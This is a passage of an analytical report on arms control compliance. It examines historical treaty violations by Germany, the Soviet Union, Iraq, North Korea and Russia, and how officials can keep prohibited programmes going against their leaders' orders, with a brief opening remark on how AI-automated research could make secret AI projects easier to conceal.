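A closed regime is far better than an open one at keeping a secret shared by a thousand people, but either can probably keep one shared by fifty. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement enters into force. A secret project would then need chips but few human experts. Automation would make concealment easier everywhere, but it would help open states most, because their projects would otherwise involve more potential whistleblowers.

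## Leaders' circumstances when past agreements were violated

Eight well-known violations since 1919 provide a rough check on the earlier arguments about leaders who are insecure, well established or old.

Much of the detail below comes from *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018), in which Koch, Scheber and Guthe asked the same twelve questions about German, Soviet, Iraqi and North Korean violations. Their publisher, the National Institute for Public Policy, has long been sceptical of arms control and also published Dodge and Hochberg's essay. Koch and colleagues themselves cite the strategist Colin Gray's argument that real arms control is possible only between states that don't need it. They chose violations that are no longer in dispute, so their basic facts are mostly uncontroversial, but their general conclusions about who cheats need more caution.

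As before, detection in the table means convincing evidence and not mere suspicion.

| Violation | Who decided, and when | Age | Years in power | Regime | Main threats to his position | Detection | Penalty | Still in power when it came? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's secret work in the Soviet Union | General von Seeckt, with some ministers' knowledge, 1921 | 54 | 1 (as army chief) | Democracy | Frequent changes of government | December 1926 | None from abroad | No penalty came; he lost his post in October 1926 |
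| German rearmament | Hitler, February 1933 | 43 | Less than 1 | Democracy, soon a personalist regime | The president and the army | By October 1933 | Protests in 1935, then a favourable naval treaty | Yes |
| Soviet biological weapons | Brezhnev's government, 1973 (treaty in force from 1975) | 66 | 8 | Party-based | Few | 1989 | Private diplomatic pressure from 1990 | No, died 1982 |
| Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk | Brezhnev's government, September 1979 | 72 | 14 | Party-based | Few, but poor health | July 1983 | Diplomatic pressure; radar given up in 1989 | No, died 1982 |
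| Iraq's nuclear programme | Saddam Hussein, 1981 (earlier intentions disputed) | 44 | 2 (as president) | Personalist | War with Iran, Israeli attack, opposition at home | Mid-1991 | Inspections, and sanctions until 2003 | Yes |
| North Korea's plutonium | Kim Il Sung, date unknown | 73 or more | 37 or more | Personalist, with a ruling party | South Korea and the United States | September 1992 | Threats, then an aid deal in October 1994 | Died July 1994, before the deal |
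| North Korea's uranium enrichment | Probably Kim Jong Il, date unknown | Unknown, probably 50s | Unknown | Personalist, with a ruling party | Famine and economic collapse | 2002 | Loss of fuel aid in 2002; UN sanctions from 2006, after open tests | Yes |
| Russia's banned missile | Probably Putin, mid-2000s | About 53 | About 5 | Personalist, with elections | Few; fear of uprisings | By 2013 | Sanctions on two firms in 2017; end of the treaty in 2019 | Yes |

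### Hitler's rearmament

Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took over a secret rearmament programme that the army had built up under the Weimar Republic. Four days later he told leading generals that rebuilding the armed forces was essential to his plans. Notes by one of those present record him saying that the build-up would be the most dangerous time, because France, if it had real statesmen, would attack before Germany was ready. Hitler therefore knew that France had time to respond, and he gambled that it would not.

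He was also insecure at home. President Paul von Hindenburg had parted with three chancellors since the previous May, and the army could have removed Hitler too. Rearmament gave the officers what they wanted, so it strengthened Hitler's position long before Germany had an army fit for war. In the earlier formula, this violation lowered the leader's exit hazard. When Hindenburg died in August 1934, Hitler took over his powers and soldiers swore a personal oath to him.

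For two years Germany claimed to respect the Treaty of Versailles. During that time, according to Koch and colleagues, Hitler expanded the air force under civilian cover, put the main paramilitary organisations under the army and ordered hundreds of tanks. In March 1935 he began breaking the treaty openly, renouncing its military clauses and announcing conscription, an air force and an army of 500,000 men.

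Britain, France and Italy protested in April. In June Britain signed a naval agreement that allowed Germany a fleet 35% the size of its own, including submarines, which Versailles had banned. German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland the following March, and again the response was only verbal. According to Koch and colleagues, historians agree that French or British forces could quickly have driven them out, but France badly overestimated the German army. After first using deception to hide his preparations, Hitler was now using it to hide how weak he still was.

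No serious penalty for the violation ever came. Britain and France went to war in 1939 because Germany had invaded Poland.

Hitler thought about how long he would live. In November 1937, aged 48, he told his senior commanders that Germany had to solve what he called its problem of space by 1943–45 at the latest, before its rivals caught up in weapons. He asked them to treat his remarks as his testament if he died. This suggests that a sense of limited time can make a leader hurry, but it is weak evidence about his decision to rearm, because he had begun rearming more than four years earlier.

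### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed each side to build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outwards, because large radars inside a country could guide a nationwide missile defence. The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk stood about 760 kilometres from the nearest border and looked north-east across Siberia, according to the National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a secret American report based on satellite images.

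The Soviet government approved the radar in September 1979 as part of a plan for several new ones, according to Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002). Leonid Brezhnev was 72 and in poor health, but there is no sign that his age affected the choice. In *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), the analyst Michael Krepon quotes two former Soviet officials who say that Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff settled the choice, mainly for economic reasons. A legal site near Norilsk, in the far north, would have meant building on permafrost without the necessary roads and railways. Officials had prepared a cover story that the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty permitted.

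The Krasnoyarsk radar's cheaper construction saved money early, while the radar itself offered a smaller benefit that would come much later. Podvig argues that the gap in early-warning coverage it would have filled was not a serious problem, because the only American missiles that could exploit it were unsuited to a disarming first strike. The expected penalty was also small. According to Koch and colleagues, Russian commentators say the government expected the United States to find the radar quickly and treat it as a technical violation. The leadership was therefore not counting on long secrecy, or on dying before the penalty came.

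The Americans identified the radar in July 1983, at least two years after construction began and eight months after Brezhnev's death. Ustinov died in December 1984. The United States demanded that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar, but did little to punish it. President Reagan stopped observing the limits of an unratified missile treaty in 1986, a step that Koch and colleagues consider only loosely connected to the Krasnoyarsk radar. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Won't Scrap ABM Pact*, he decided in 1988 not to declare a "material breach", a declaration that would have allowed the United States to suspend the ABM Treaty at once.

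Mikhail Gorbachev inherited the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar in March 1985. By December 1986, a Communist Party official had admitted in an internal note that the radar violated the ABM Treaty, as Hoffman showed from Kremlin papers in *The Glasnost tours* (2010). The government kept bargaining anyway. Its senior ministers answered the American accusation by pointing to a new American radar in Greenland, in a memo held by the National Security Archive, *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*. Gorbachev did not agree to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar until September 1989.

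The following month his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told parliament that the radar was an open violation and as big as the Egyptian pyramids, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He also said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman doubts this because Shevardnadze had signed the ministers' memo two years earlier.

The Soviet Union gave up an expensive radar ten years after the decision to build it, under Gorbachev, Brezhnev's third successor. A new leader can admit such a violation more easily because he can blame his predecessors, but Gorbachev took more than four years to do so, even though he badly wanted better relations with the West.

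### Iraq's programme before 1991

Iraq had been a party to the NPT for almost a decade when Saddam Hussein became president in 1979. Historians disagree about whether he already wanted a bomb when Iraq bought a French reactor in the 1970s. After Israel destroyed that reactor in June 1981, Saddam approved a secret programme to enrich uranium. He put Jafar Dhia Jafar, a physicist he had been keeping under arrest, in charge of it.

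Saddam was 44 and had dominated the government since well before he became president. But Iraq was at war with Iran, which drove the Iraqi army back across the border in 1982 and demanded Saddam's removal as a condition of peace. An enrichment programme could do little to help him in that war, so it made sense mainly for a ruler who expected to survive the war and stay in power for many years, like the patient leader who chose the slow programme in the earlier example.

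International inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared reactors and found nothing missing. They checked only the material and buildings that a government declared at the time, and some of the secret work was in other buildings at the same site.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq's regime started a crash effort to make a single bomb within months, using reactor fuel that inspectors were monitoring. The inspectors would have noticed the missing fuel, but possibly too late to act. Bombing by the American-led coalition ended the effort in early 1991.

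Defeat in the Gulf War forced Iraq to let inspectors in, and by the middle of 1991 they had found its enrichment equipment with help from a defector. The discovery had taken ten years, and Saddam was still in power when it happened.

It is hard to say how much Saddam was punished for this violation, because the UN first imposed the sanctions over Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. In April 1991 it made lifting them depend partly on disarmament, and they stayed in place until 2003. Ordinary Iraqis suffered far more than Saddam did. Koch and colleagues report that his regime still raised an estimated $11 billion during the 1990s, partly through the black market, and used oil vouchers to buy support abroad.

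The United States and its allies overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003, largely over forbidden weapons that Iraq had mostly destroyed soon after the 1991 war. In 1981, a leader with a combined discount rate of 5% would have given a penalty 22 years away a third of its full weight, while a leader with a rate of 25% would have given it less than half of one percent.

### North Korea's two violations

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 because the Soviet Union made joining a condition for supplying nuclear power reactors, which never arrived. Kim Il Sung was 73 and had ruled since 1948. His government had begun building its own reactor at Yongbyon in 1979, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How did aid first get linked to North Korea's nukes*, and the reactor started running in 1986. Kim may therefore have meant to cheat when he joined. Nobody outside North Korea has produced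 a document that dates his decision.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave North Korea 18 months to accept inspections, but North Korea took more than six years. In May 1992 it declared 90 grams of plutonium. By September inspectors had found discrepancies in its account and had asked to see two undeclared sites. North Korea refused, and in 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The United States considered military action and sanctions, but few of its allies were willing to support either.

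Kim Il Sung died in July 1994, during the crisis over North Korea's first violation. The crisis ended in October, when his son's government signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea would freeze its reactors in return for aid in the form of fuel oil and two new reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. The new reactors were never finished, although the United States, Japan and South Korea had contributed about $2.4 billion by the end of 2005, according to Koch and colleagues.

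Kim Jong Il needed four years to consolidate his control, during a famine, according to The National Interest's *A History of North Korea's Nuclear Nightmare*. North Korea also began a secret programme to enrich uranium, though the Center for American Progress comments that perhaps only Kim knew exactly when. The Hindu reported an account by Abdul Qadeer Khan, the scientist behind Pakistan's bomb, that suggests it began in the 1990s. If Khan was right, the decision may have come while Kim was at his least secure, or even while his father was still alive.

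American officials confronted North Korea in October 2002 and said that it had admitted the programme, which it then denied. *Did North Korea Cheat* questions how good the American evidence was and accuses Washington of blurring the line between enriching uranium for weapons and for power stations. The Agreed Framework doesn't mention enrichment by name, as the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Admits Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* points out, but the agreement required North Korea to carry out a 1992 declaration with South Korea that ruled out any enrichment. In 2010 the regime showed a visiting American scientist a plant with 2,000 centrifuges. The visit removed most doubt that North Korea had a serious programme, but left doubt about how far the programme had got by 2002.

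The United States and its partners stopped supplying fuel oil in December 2002. North Korea restarted Yongbyon and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, with one day's notice instead of the required three months. UN sanctions began only in 2006, after missile launches and then a nuclear test. North Korea therefore incurred the heaviest penalties for things it did openly. Kim Jong Il stayed in power until he died in 2011. Koch and colleagues argue that the regime could tolerate sanctions as long as trade with China and the black market protected the elite.

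Kim Jong Il could have been patient and still chosen to cheat. He had watched his father's violation lead to an aid deal, so he had reason to expect that a second violation would also bring benefits.

### Russia's banned missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended in 2001, as scheduled. Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia had probably begun developing a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. By his account, Russia first tested it at long range from a fixed launcher, which would have been legal for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. It then tested the same missile at short range from a mobile launcher, so neither test looked illegal by itself. Russia denies that the missile can fly further than the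 treaty allowed.

Who approved the missile, and when, is still unknown. In the mid-2000s, Vladimir Putin was about 53 and had been president since 2000. He was popular and oil income was rising, although uprisings had recently toppled governments in Georgia and Ukraine. Some later decisions may have come after May 2008, when Dmitry Medvedev became president and Putin prime minister. Krepon guesses that the Russian General Staff wanted back the missiles that Gorbachev had given up and that Putin agreed, but he calls this speculation.

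Putin could have withdrawn from the treaty on six months' notice. Withdrawing would have put the blame on Russia and freed the United States to build similar missiles, while a secret violation kept the Americans restrained for more than a decade.

The United States raised the missile with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in 2014. The Obama administration considered economic and military responses but took no public action, according to Koch and colleagues. In December 2017 the Trump administration restricted exports to two Russian firms involved in the missile, and in August 2019 the United States left the treaty. Putin was in office throughout and still is. The end of the treaty was probably not a heavy penalty for him, since he had complained for years that it bound Russia while Russia's neighbours could build such missiles freely.

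### What the cases support

In three of the eight cases, one involving Seeckt and two involving Brezhnev, the leader was no longer in power by the time other countries had convincing evidence of the violation. In the other five, the likely decision-maker was still in power. Leaders sometimes escape a penalty because it comes too late to affect them, but in these cases the penalty was more often weak or never came. Only Saddam and Kim Jong Il faced heavy sanctions in office, and much of that punishment was for Saddam's invasion of Kuwait and Kim's open weapons tests.

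The leaders who outlasted detection all ran personalist regimes, or in Hitler's case were creating one. A personalist ruler may therefore be more likely than a Soviet party secretary or a democratic minister to still be in office when late penalties arrive. But a personalist ruler is also well placed to shift the burden of those penalties onto everyone else. Eight cases are far too few to establish this pattern, and they may omit personalist rulers who fell soon after starting a programme and left nothing for inspectors to find.

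The violators have no common profile. They ranged in age from 43 to at least 73, and had held power for anything from a few days to several decades. Hitler was insecure at home and Saddam was fighting a war, while Brezhnev and Putin seem to have been fairly secure. No leader began any of the eight programmes as a last attempt to avoid losing power, which fits the argument that a slow covert programme can't save him in time. The closest case is Saddam's crash effort of 1990, which built on years of secret work.

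A low expected penalty explains more of the cases than age or tenure does. Soviet officials expected the Americans to dismiss the radar as unimportant, and North Korea's experience gave it good reason to expect concessions. Hitler is a partial exception, since he thought France might attack. This pattern is easy to exaggerate in hindsight, though, because we know the responses were weak and can only partly reconstruct what the leaders expected.

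### Why known violations cannot give a rate

All eight cases are discovered violations. They leave out violations that stayed secret and leaders who kept their agreements, so they can't show how often leaders cheat or which leaders cheat most.

Brezhnev and Kim Il Sung were each over 70 when they made at least one of their decisions to violate an arms agreement. A list of violations can't show whether age is linked to cheating, because it includes no leaders who complied, and leaders over 70 may have been just as common among them.

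Koch and colleagues concede that their sample may be skewed because every case in it is a violation, but they argue that agreements nobody has ever violated are rare. This may be true, though confirming it would require a count of agreements, and uneventful ones are easy to overlook. Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, lists 29 agreements, or groups of agreements, on conventional forces in Europe since 1919. Ten are still in force, including a 1920 treaty on the Arctic islands of Svalbard and a 1921 convention that demilitarised the Åland Islands between Sweden and Finland. These ten may still have been violated, since a violation doesn't necessarily end an agreement.

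Even if known violations were typical in other ways, they would understate how often leaders leave office before their violations are detected. Suppose leaders start 20 covert programmes in the same year. Other countries find ten of them after four years, while the leaders responsible are still in office, and will find the other ten after 25 years, when those leaders have left. A researcher who looks after 15 years sees only the first ten and concludes that leaders are always still in office when their violations are detected.

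Detection also varies with regime type, which could distort the table in either direction. Closed regimes probably hide violations better, so autocracies may have cheated even more often than the table suggests. But Western intelligence services watched the Soviet Union, Iraq and North Korea much more closely than they watched friendly democracies, so the table may undercount violations by democracies.

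Researchers' nationality also affects which accusations they count as violations. The Soviet Union complained that American radars in Greenland and Britain broke the ABM Treaty. The United States replied that it was only modernising radars that the treaty had permitted from the start. A Russian study might well have counted these radars as violations.

### The comparison group a proper test would need

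A proper test would start from agreements and follow every leader whom they bound, including those who never came under suspicion. The natural unit is a leader-year, meaning one leader bound by one agreement for one year. For each of them, researchers would need to:

- record the leader's age, time in office, regime and the threats he or she faced as they stood in that year, before anyone knew how things would turn out;
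- date each violation from the decision to start it, since the detection date may fall under a different leader;
- separate leaders who started a violation from those who inherited one and let it continue, as Gorbachev did for more than four years;
- estimate how likely inspectors or foreign intelligence were to notice cheating in that country, so that a lack of known violations in a well-watched state counts for more than in one that nobody could see into.

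Comparing parties to the same agreement would be the most useful, because they would all have made the same promise. Researchers could also compare successive leaders of one country, which would hold geography and long-standing rivalries roughly constant. But a new leader often takes over when much else is changing.

Hidden violations would be harder to find. Some of the best evidence on Germany, the Soviet Union and Iraq emerged after the regime lost a war or collapsed. North Korea's files remain closed, and democracies keep many of theirs secret for decades. A study limited to countries with open archives would include too many failed regimes, whose leaders may have been unusually reckless or insecure.

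Violations are also probably so rare that even a complete record might reveal only very large differences between leaders. If one kind of leader started a violation in 1% of leader-years and another in 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 leader-years of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. The NPT alone covers more than 8,000 leader-years since 1970, but there are only a handful of known weapons programmes by governments bound by it. The true rate of such violations is probably well below 1%.

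## When military and scientific organisations keep a violation going

A leader's time horizon can explain a violation only if the leader controls it. Some past violators had less control than a table of names and ages suggests. General von Seeckt commanded an army, not a government, and the Soviet defence ministry seems to have chosen the site at Krasnoyarsk largely for its own reasons. A leader may have had any of four roles in a violation:

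- The leader ordered it, as Brezhnev's government did with the Soviet biological weapons programme.
- The leader inherited or discovered it and let it continue. Mikhail Gorbachev did this with the same programme, for at least his last year and a half in office.
- Nobody told the leader. Officers of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) kept a poison for five years after President Nixon had ordered the government to destroy such stocks.
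- The leader tried to stop it and failed. Boris Yeltsin may be an example, although he may not have tried very hard.

### Why officials may not do as they are told

Economists speak of a principal-agent problem when one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who has different interests and whose work the principal can't fully observe. A head of government relies on generals, scientists and officials both to run a weapons programme and to close it. They know far more about the programme than the leader does, and their careers and budgets may depend on it.

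Suppose the officials gain 5 units a year from keeping a programme that the leader has ordered them to end. Each year there is a 10% chance that the leader finds out and dismisses them, in which case they lose 30 units. Their expected loss is 3 units a year, so they carry on. If the chance were 20%, the expected loss would be 6 and they would stop. But if the leader never dismissed anybody, they would carry on however often he found out.

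Officials may also have a longer time horizon than the leader. A scientist of 40 can expect another two decades of work, while a leader with an exit hazard of 20% has a 37% chance of still being in office in five years. An official who can delay an unwelcome order for that long will probably be serving a different leader by then. A long career also makes slow programmes more attractive to officials.

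### How Soviet scientists obtained a weapons programme

The Soviet Union began working on biological weapons in about 1928, after three wars in which disease had caused more Russian casualties than weapons had. The programme expanded greatly four decades later, and scientists had a large part in this. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes how the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo (the Communist Party's top committee), wanted money for genetic engineering, in which Soviet science was far behind. Ovchinnikov apparently argued that the new methods were vital to defence. Former weapons scientists credit him with saying that the party would never pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas is unsure whether he said it. Several scientists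 thought Ovchinnikov cared little about the weapons and wanted funds and influence.

The United States had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, which might have weakened his case. But Soviet officials seem not to have believed it. In 1972 their health minister visited former American weapons laboratories and complained that the tour was superficial.

According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), Brezhnev's government approved the expansion of the biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, and a decree of 1973 started the work. Meanwhile the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, and the programme violated it from March 1975, when the convention came into force. Britain had proposed on-site verification, but the American and Soviet negotiators removed it from the final text.

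The programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities under the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight plants were kept ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if the leadership expected a major war. By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents with their delivery systems.

Very few of the people involved officially knew the programme's purpose. Slides on Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history of the programme, from the University of Maryland research centre CISSM, describe layered cover stories. Outsiders were told that an institute did civilian research, and most of its staff were told that it worked on defence against biological attack. Only a small group was cleared to know about the weapons. At one institute, this group was 30 of 4,200 staff, though one former scientist thought that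 anybody who worked there must have guessed. KGB officers told the scientists that the Americans had a secret programme too, but never showed them any evidence.

Leitenberg thinks three groups kept the programme going: a few senior members of the Academy of Sciences, a directorate of the General Staff, and officials of the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw all weapons development. According to the CISSM slides, the defence ministry was unenthusiastic about the expansion at first. By 1990 the ministry was the programme's most stubborn defender, perhaps because it wanted to protect the staff, buildings and secrets it had accumulated over two decades.

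Biopreparat also kept receiving money. Ken Alibek was its deputy director before he emigrated to the United States in 1992. His memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), describes a planning official who had 300 million roubles for him in 1990 and practically begged him to find ways to spend it. Alibek suggested civilian medicine, since Soviet hospitals were short of basic supplies. The official replied that suggestions like that would get him no money at all.

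### Concealment under Gorbachev

Gorbachev wanted far-reaching arms control. By November 1986 the Politburo was discussing the destruction of the Soviet biological weapons stocks, because a planned treaty on chemical weapons might bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. The officials responsible had 18 months to destroy the stocks, but they obtained repeated extensions, according to the CISSM slides, and advanced research continued throughout.

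In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. Soviet officials then had to decide how to answer questions about it. Hoffman (2010) traces their debate in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, using papers kept by Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official who worked on arms control.

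On 5 January 1990 the Soviet foreign ministry proposed telling the West that an investigation was under way into the 1979 anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, and exchanging some information with the Americans. Five days later the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict all the Soviet Union's earlier statements that it had never had biological weapons. The next day the deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, withdrew the proposal and blamed unfortunate wording.

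If Alibek's account is right, the KGB instead wanted the Soviet Union to scrap its production lines. A KGB colleague told him that the agency's chairman, Vladimir Kryuchkov, had written to Gorbachev recommending this because Pasechnik had already given the secret away. Alibek agreed, and they took the idea to the minister for the medical industry, who told them "It will never happen" and sent them out. Even these reformers did not intend full compliance, as Alibek wanted to keep the research and the stored strains, from which he thought the programme could return to full capacity in three or four months.

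The American and British ambassadors protested jointly on 14 May 1990, by Hoffman's account, though Leitenberg puts the protest in March. When Alibek delivered the officials' draft reply to the foreign ministry, Karpov said he knew none of it was true. That August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, assured his American counterpart that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons.

### What Gorbachev knew

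Historians agree that Gorbachev knew about the programme by 15 May 1990. On that day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, sent him a memo he had requested about it. Gorbachev discussed the matter privately with President Bush at Camp David on 2 June. He nevertheless kept denying to Bush, the British prime minister Margaret Thatcher, and others that there had been a programme.

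Gorbachev's earlier role is less clear. Hoffman considers it unknown, while Leitenberg says the Politburo's documents prove with "absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew of the illegal programme. The CISSM slides list Gorbachev, Yazov, Zaikov and Kryuchkov as the only four people who knew everything.

The discussions of November 1986 are the best evidence that Gorbachev knew of the programme before Pasechnik defected. He led the Politburo, and it is hard to believe that its members planned to destroy a weapons stockpile without his knowledge. But the records do not show how much detail he received. Alibek's story about Kryuchkov's memo adds little, because he heard it second-hand and it concerns the months after the defection. Alibek may also be wrong about some parts of the programme outside his own work. He describes plans to put biological agents on intercontinental missiles, but Leitenberg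 found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever had such a warhead.

Gorbachev probably knew from about 1986 that there was an illegal programme, but he probably never had a full and honest account of it. Zaikov's memo was selective, and according to the CISSM slides it contained some false information, including a claim that the Americans were doing the same. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials were lying to each other as well as to foreigners.

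This makes Gorbachev's inaction easier to understand, though not to excuse. He had accepted deep cuts in missiles and tanks over the objections of the same generals. But by the time of the Western protest, the Baltic republics were breaking away, food was running short and Yeltsin was challenging him for power. Later that year he turned to the army and the KGB for support, and closing the programme would have meant a fight with them. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when American and British leaders or diplomats pressed Gorbachev and Shevardnadze about the programme, without success. The two governments kept their protests private, partly because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev further.

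### Yeltsin's decree

Yeltsin had not started the programme and had much less reason to protect it. In early 1992 he admitted under American pressure that it had existed, and on 11 April he issued a decree ending it. He also told the American and British governments that he would soon dismiss the officials who had run it. He never dismissed them, although two of them had advised him to continue the programme. He put another of these officials, General Anatoly Kuntsevich, in charge of the commission meant to oversee its closure.

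In a letter obtained by The Spectator (1993), the British and American foreign ministers told their Russian counterpart in August 1992 that they were still "very concerned" about parts of the programme. In September Russia signed a joint statement with the two countries, promising access to its military laboratories. Its negotiators then insisted on settling definitions and procedures before any visit to a military site, and demanded access to American military laboratories overseas in return. The talks ended in 1996 without inspectors getting into the military laboratories.

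The decree's effect is uncertain. Biopreparat and the agriculture ministry's institutes did open up, with American and European money to help them convert to civilian work, and foreign visitors could confirm that they had changed. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014, and he said it was impossible to know whether offensive work continued there. Russia denies having an offensive programme, as NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* notes, but Western governments still have doubts. The difference between the two groups may be partly because the civilian institutes could replace their weapons budgets with foreign grants, while the military laboratories had the defence ministry to protect them.

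It is also unclear whether Yeltsin really tried. He complained that his deputies were obstructing him and that he couldn't find out what was happening. The American government accepted this explanation in its reports on Russian compliance until 1995. The CISSM slides describe him as either never serious or completely incompetent. His failure to dismiss anyone supports this harsher view, because dismissal was the one step that didn't depend on the officials' cooperation. But he relied on the army during his violent conflict with parliament in 1993, and may have felt that dismissals were too risky.

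Some officials lasted far longer than the leaders they served. Oleg Ignatiev worked on biological weapons for the Military-Industrial Commission from the early 1980s and was still in charge of the subject under Yeltsin.

### Iraq's disarmament and its officials

In Iraq after 1991, officials kept behaving as if they had something to hide even though the weapons were gone. The UN Security Council had made lifting sanctions partly conditional on disarmament under inspection, but it was not obliged to lift them if Iraq complied.

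Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that if Iraq's leaders revealed more, other governments would conclude that Iraq had been lying and keep the sanctions, but the sanctions would also stay if they revealed nothing. In a lecture on the same research, Braut-Hegghammer (2023) said the problem began when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, decided to declare only what foreigners already knew. Iraqi scientists had advised admitting everything, since nobody could hide programmes with thousands of employees.

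Within weeks, the inspectors photographed a convoy of trucks carrying away nuclear equipment. Iraq then secretly destroyed large numbers of chemical and biological weapons that the inspectors had not yet found, because it feared an attack if it admitted to having them. Destroying the weapons also removed the means of proving how many there had been.

By 1995 inspectors had strong evidence that Iraq had a biological weapons programme. The senior minister Tariq Aziz wanted to admit it, while Kamel warned that this would reopen every earlier declaration. They compromised by admitting that Iraq had produced biological agents but denying that it had put them into weapons. The denial was implausible and false. After Kamel defected to Jordan a few weeks later, Iraq hurriedly handed over its hidden documents, which foreign governments took as further proof that it was always hiding something.

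The principal-agent problem was at its worst shortly before the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. By then Saddam's government had decided to give the inspectors what they asked for, but many officials did not comply. Braut-Hegghammer found in Iraqi records that the man in charge of dealing with the inspectors spent hours pleading with his staff to cooperate. Some staff had hidden valuable documents, even in their gardens, because they hoped to sell them or were waiting for the regime to fall. Some of Saddam's senior officials did not believe him when he said there were no weapons.

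Iraq ordered its officials never to mention nerve gas in any communication. It had none and meant the order to prevent misunderstandings, but foreigners interpreted such precautions as an effort to remove evidence.

### Was Saddam protecting his bodyguards?

Another explanation emphasises Saddam's personal safety more than disobedient staff. The organisations that had hidden the weapons in 1991 also guarded him. After Kamel's defection, inspectors began investigating Iraq's concealment methods, and asked to visit palaces and security offices and to learn who moved what and when. On this view, Saddam obstructed them out of the fear Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspections would help the United States overthrow him. The fear was reasonable, since the United States was using the inspections to gather intelligence.

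If Saddam was protecting his security services, the obstruction should have come from the top and concentrated on their buildings. If his staff were responsible, it should have continued at ordinary sites after he had ordered them to cooperate. The disputes of 1996 to 1998 fit the first explanation quite well, and those of early 2003 fit the second. The two explanations overlap, since Braut-Hegghammer herself notes that the security services were a "red line" for Iraq's declarations.

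*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter based on captured Iraqi records, accepts much of her argument but says it puts too much of the blame on Iraqi mismanagement. Saddam's government made more concessions when it believed they might end the sanctions. That hope shrank in March 1997, when the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the idea that sanctions should end if Iraq disarmed. Better discipline among Iraqi officials would not have restored it.

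According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, the captured records offer little support for the view, held by many after the war, that Saddam deliberately kept up doubt about his weapons to deter Iran. The records show officials worrying mainly about how the United States and the Security Council would react to each new admission. War on the Rocks traces the view partly to Saddam's interrogation, in which he said that he feared an Iranian invasion.

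### The CIA's shellfish toxin

Officials in democracies also ignore orders. Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and extended the decision in February 1970 to toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. The CIA had a small stock of toxins for covert operations, some of it stored with an army unit at Fort Detrick in Maryland. In 1975, while Congress and the press were investigating the intelligence agencies, the CIA found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, and a little cobra venom in one of its laboratories in Washington.

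The Senate's Church Committee, led by Frank Church of Idaho, held public hearings on the discovery that September. Nathan Gordon, a chemist who had headed the CIA branch responsible, testified that he had decided to keep the toxin. It was rare and very difficult to produce, and he believed that Nixon's order applied to the Defense Department. He said nobody had told him to destroy it. Richard Helms, the CIA's director at the time, testified that he had given instructions to get rid of it, but only orally.

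The stock violated a presidential order but probably not yet the Biological Weapons Convention, which gave its parties nine months from March 1975 to destroy what they had. If nobody had looked in the vault by the end of that year, the United States would have been violating the treaty without its president knowing.

Leitenberg describes another case from the same period. After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell the Soviet Union, falsely, that the United States still had a secret biological weapons programme. The message contradicted the president's promise and was meant to mislead Soviet scientists. The president's National Security Council learned of the operation only in early 1971 and had it stopped. Leitenberg concludes from interviews that it did not affect the Soviet decision to expand its own programme.

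The CIA case suggests that a democracy can lose control of a small stock that few people know about, in this case a few grams in a vault. It doesn't show that a violation as large as the Soviet network of weapons factories could survive in a democracy for two decades against a president's wishes.

### Penalties for a leader who is not in control

A threat to punish a leader works only if the leader can do something about the violation. Suppose a leader will suffer a penalty of 100 if other states find a programme still running, and they have a 50% chance of finding it. Ordering officials to close the programme reduces the expected penalty by 50 if they always obey, but by only 10 if they obey one time in five.

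If giving the order means a loss of 15 for a leader, because it might turn the generals against him, the leader with obedient officials still gives it and the weaker leader does not. Doubling the penalty to 200 would change the weaker leader's mind, since the order would then reduce his expected loss by 20. But the programme would still survive four times out of five.

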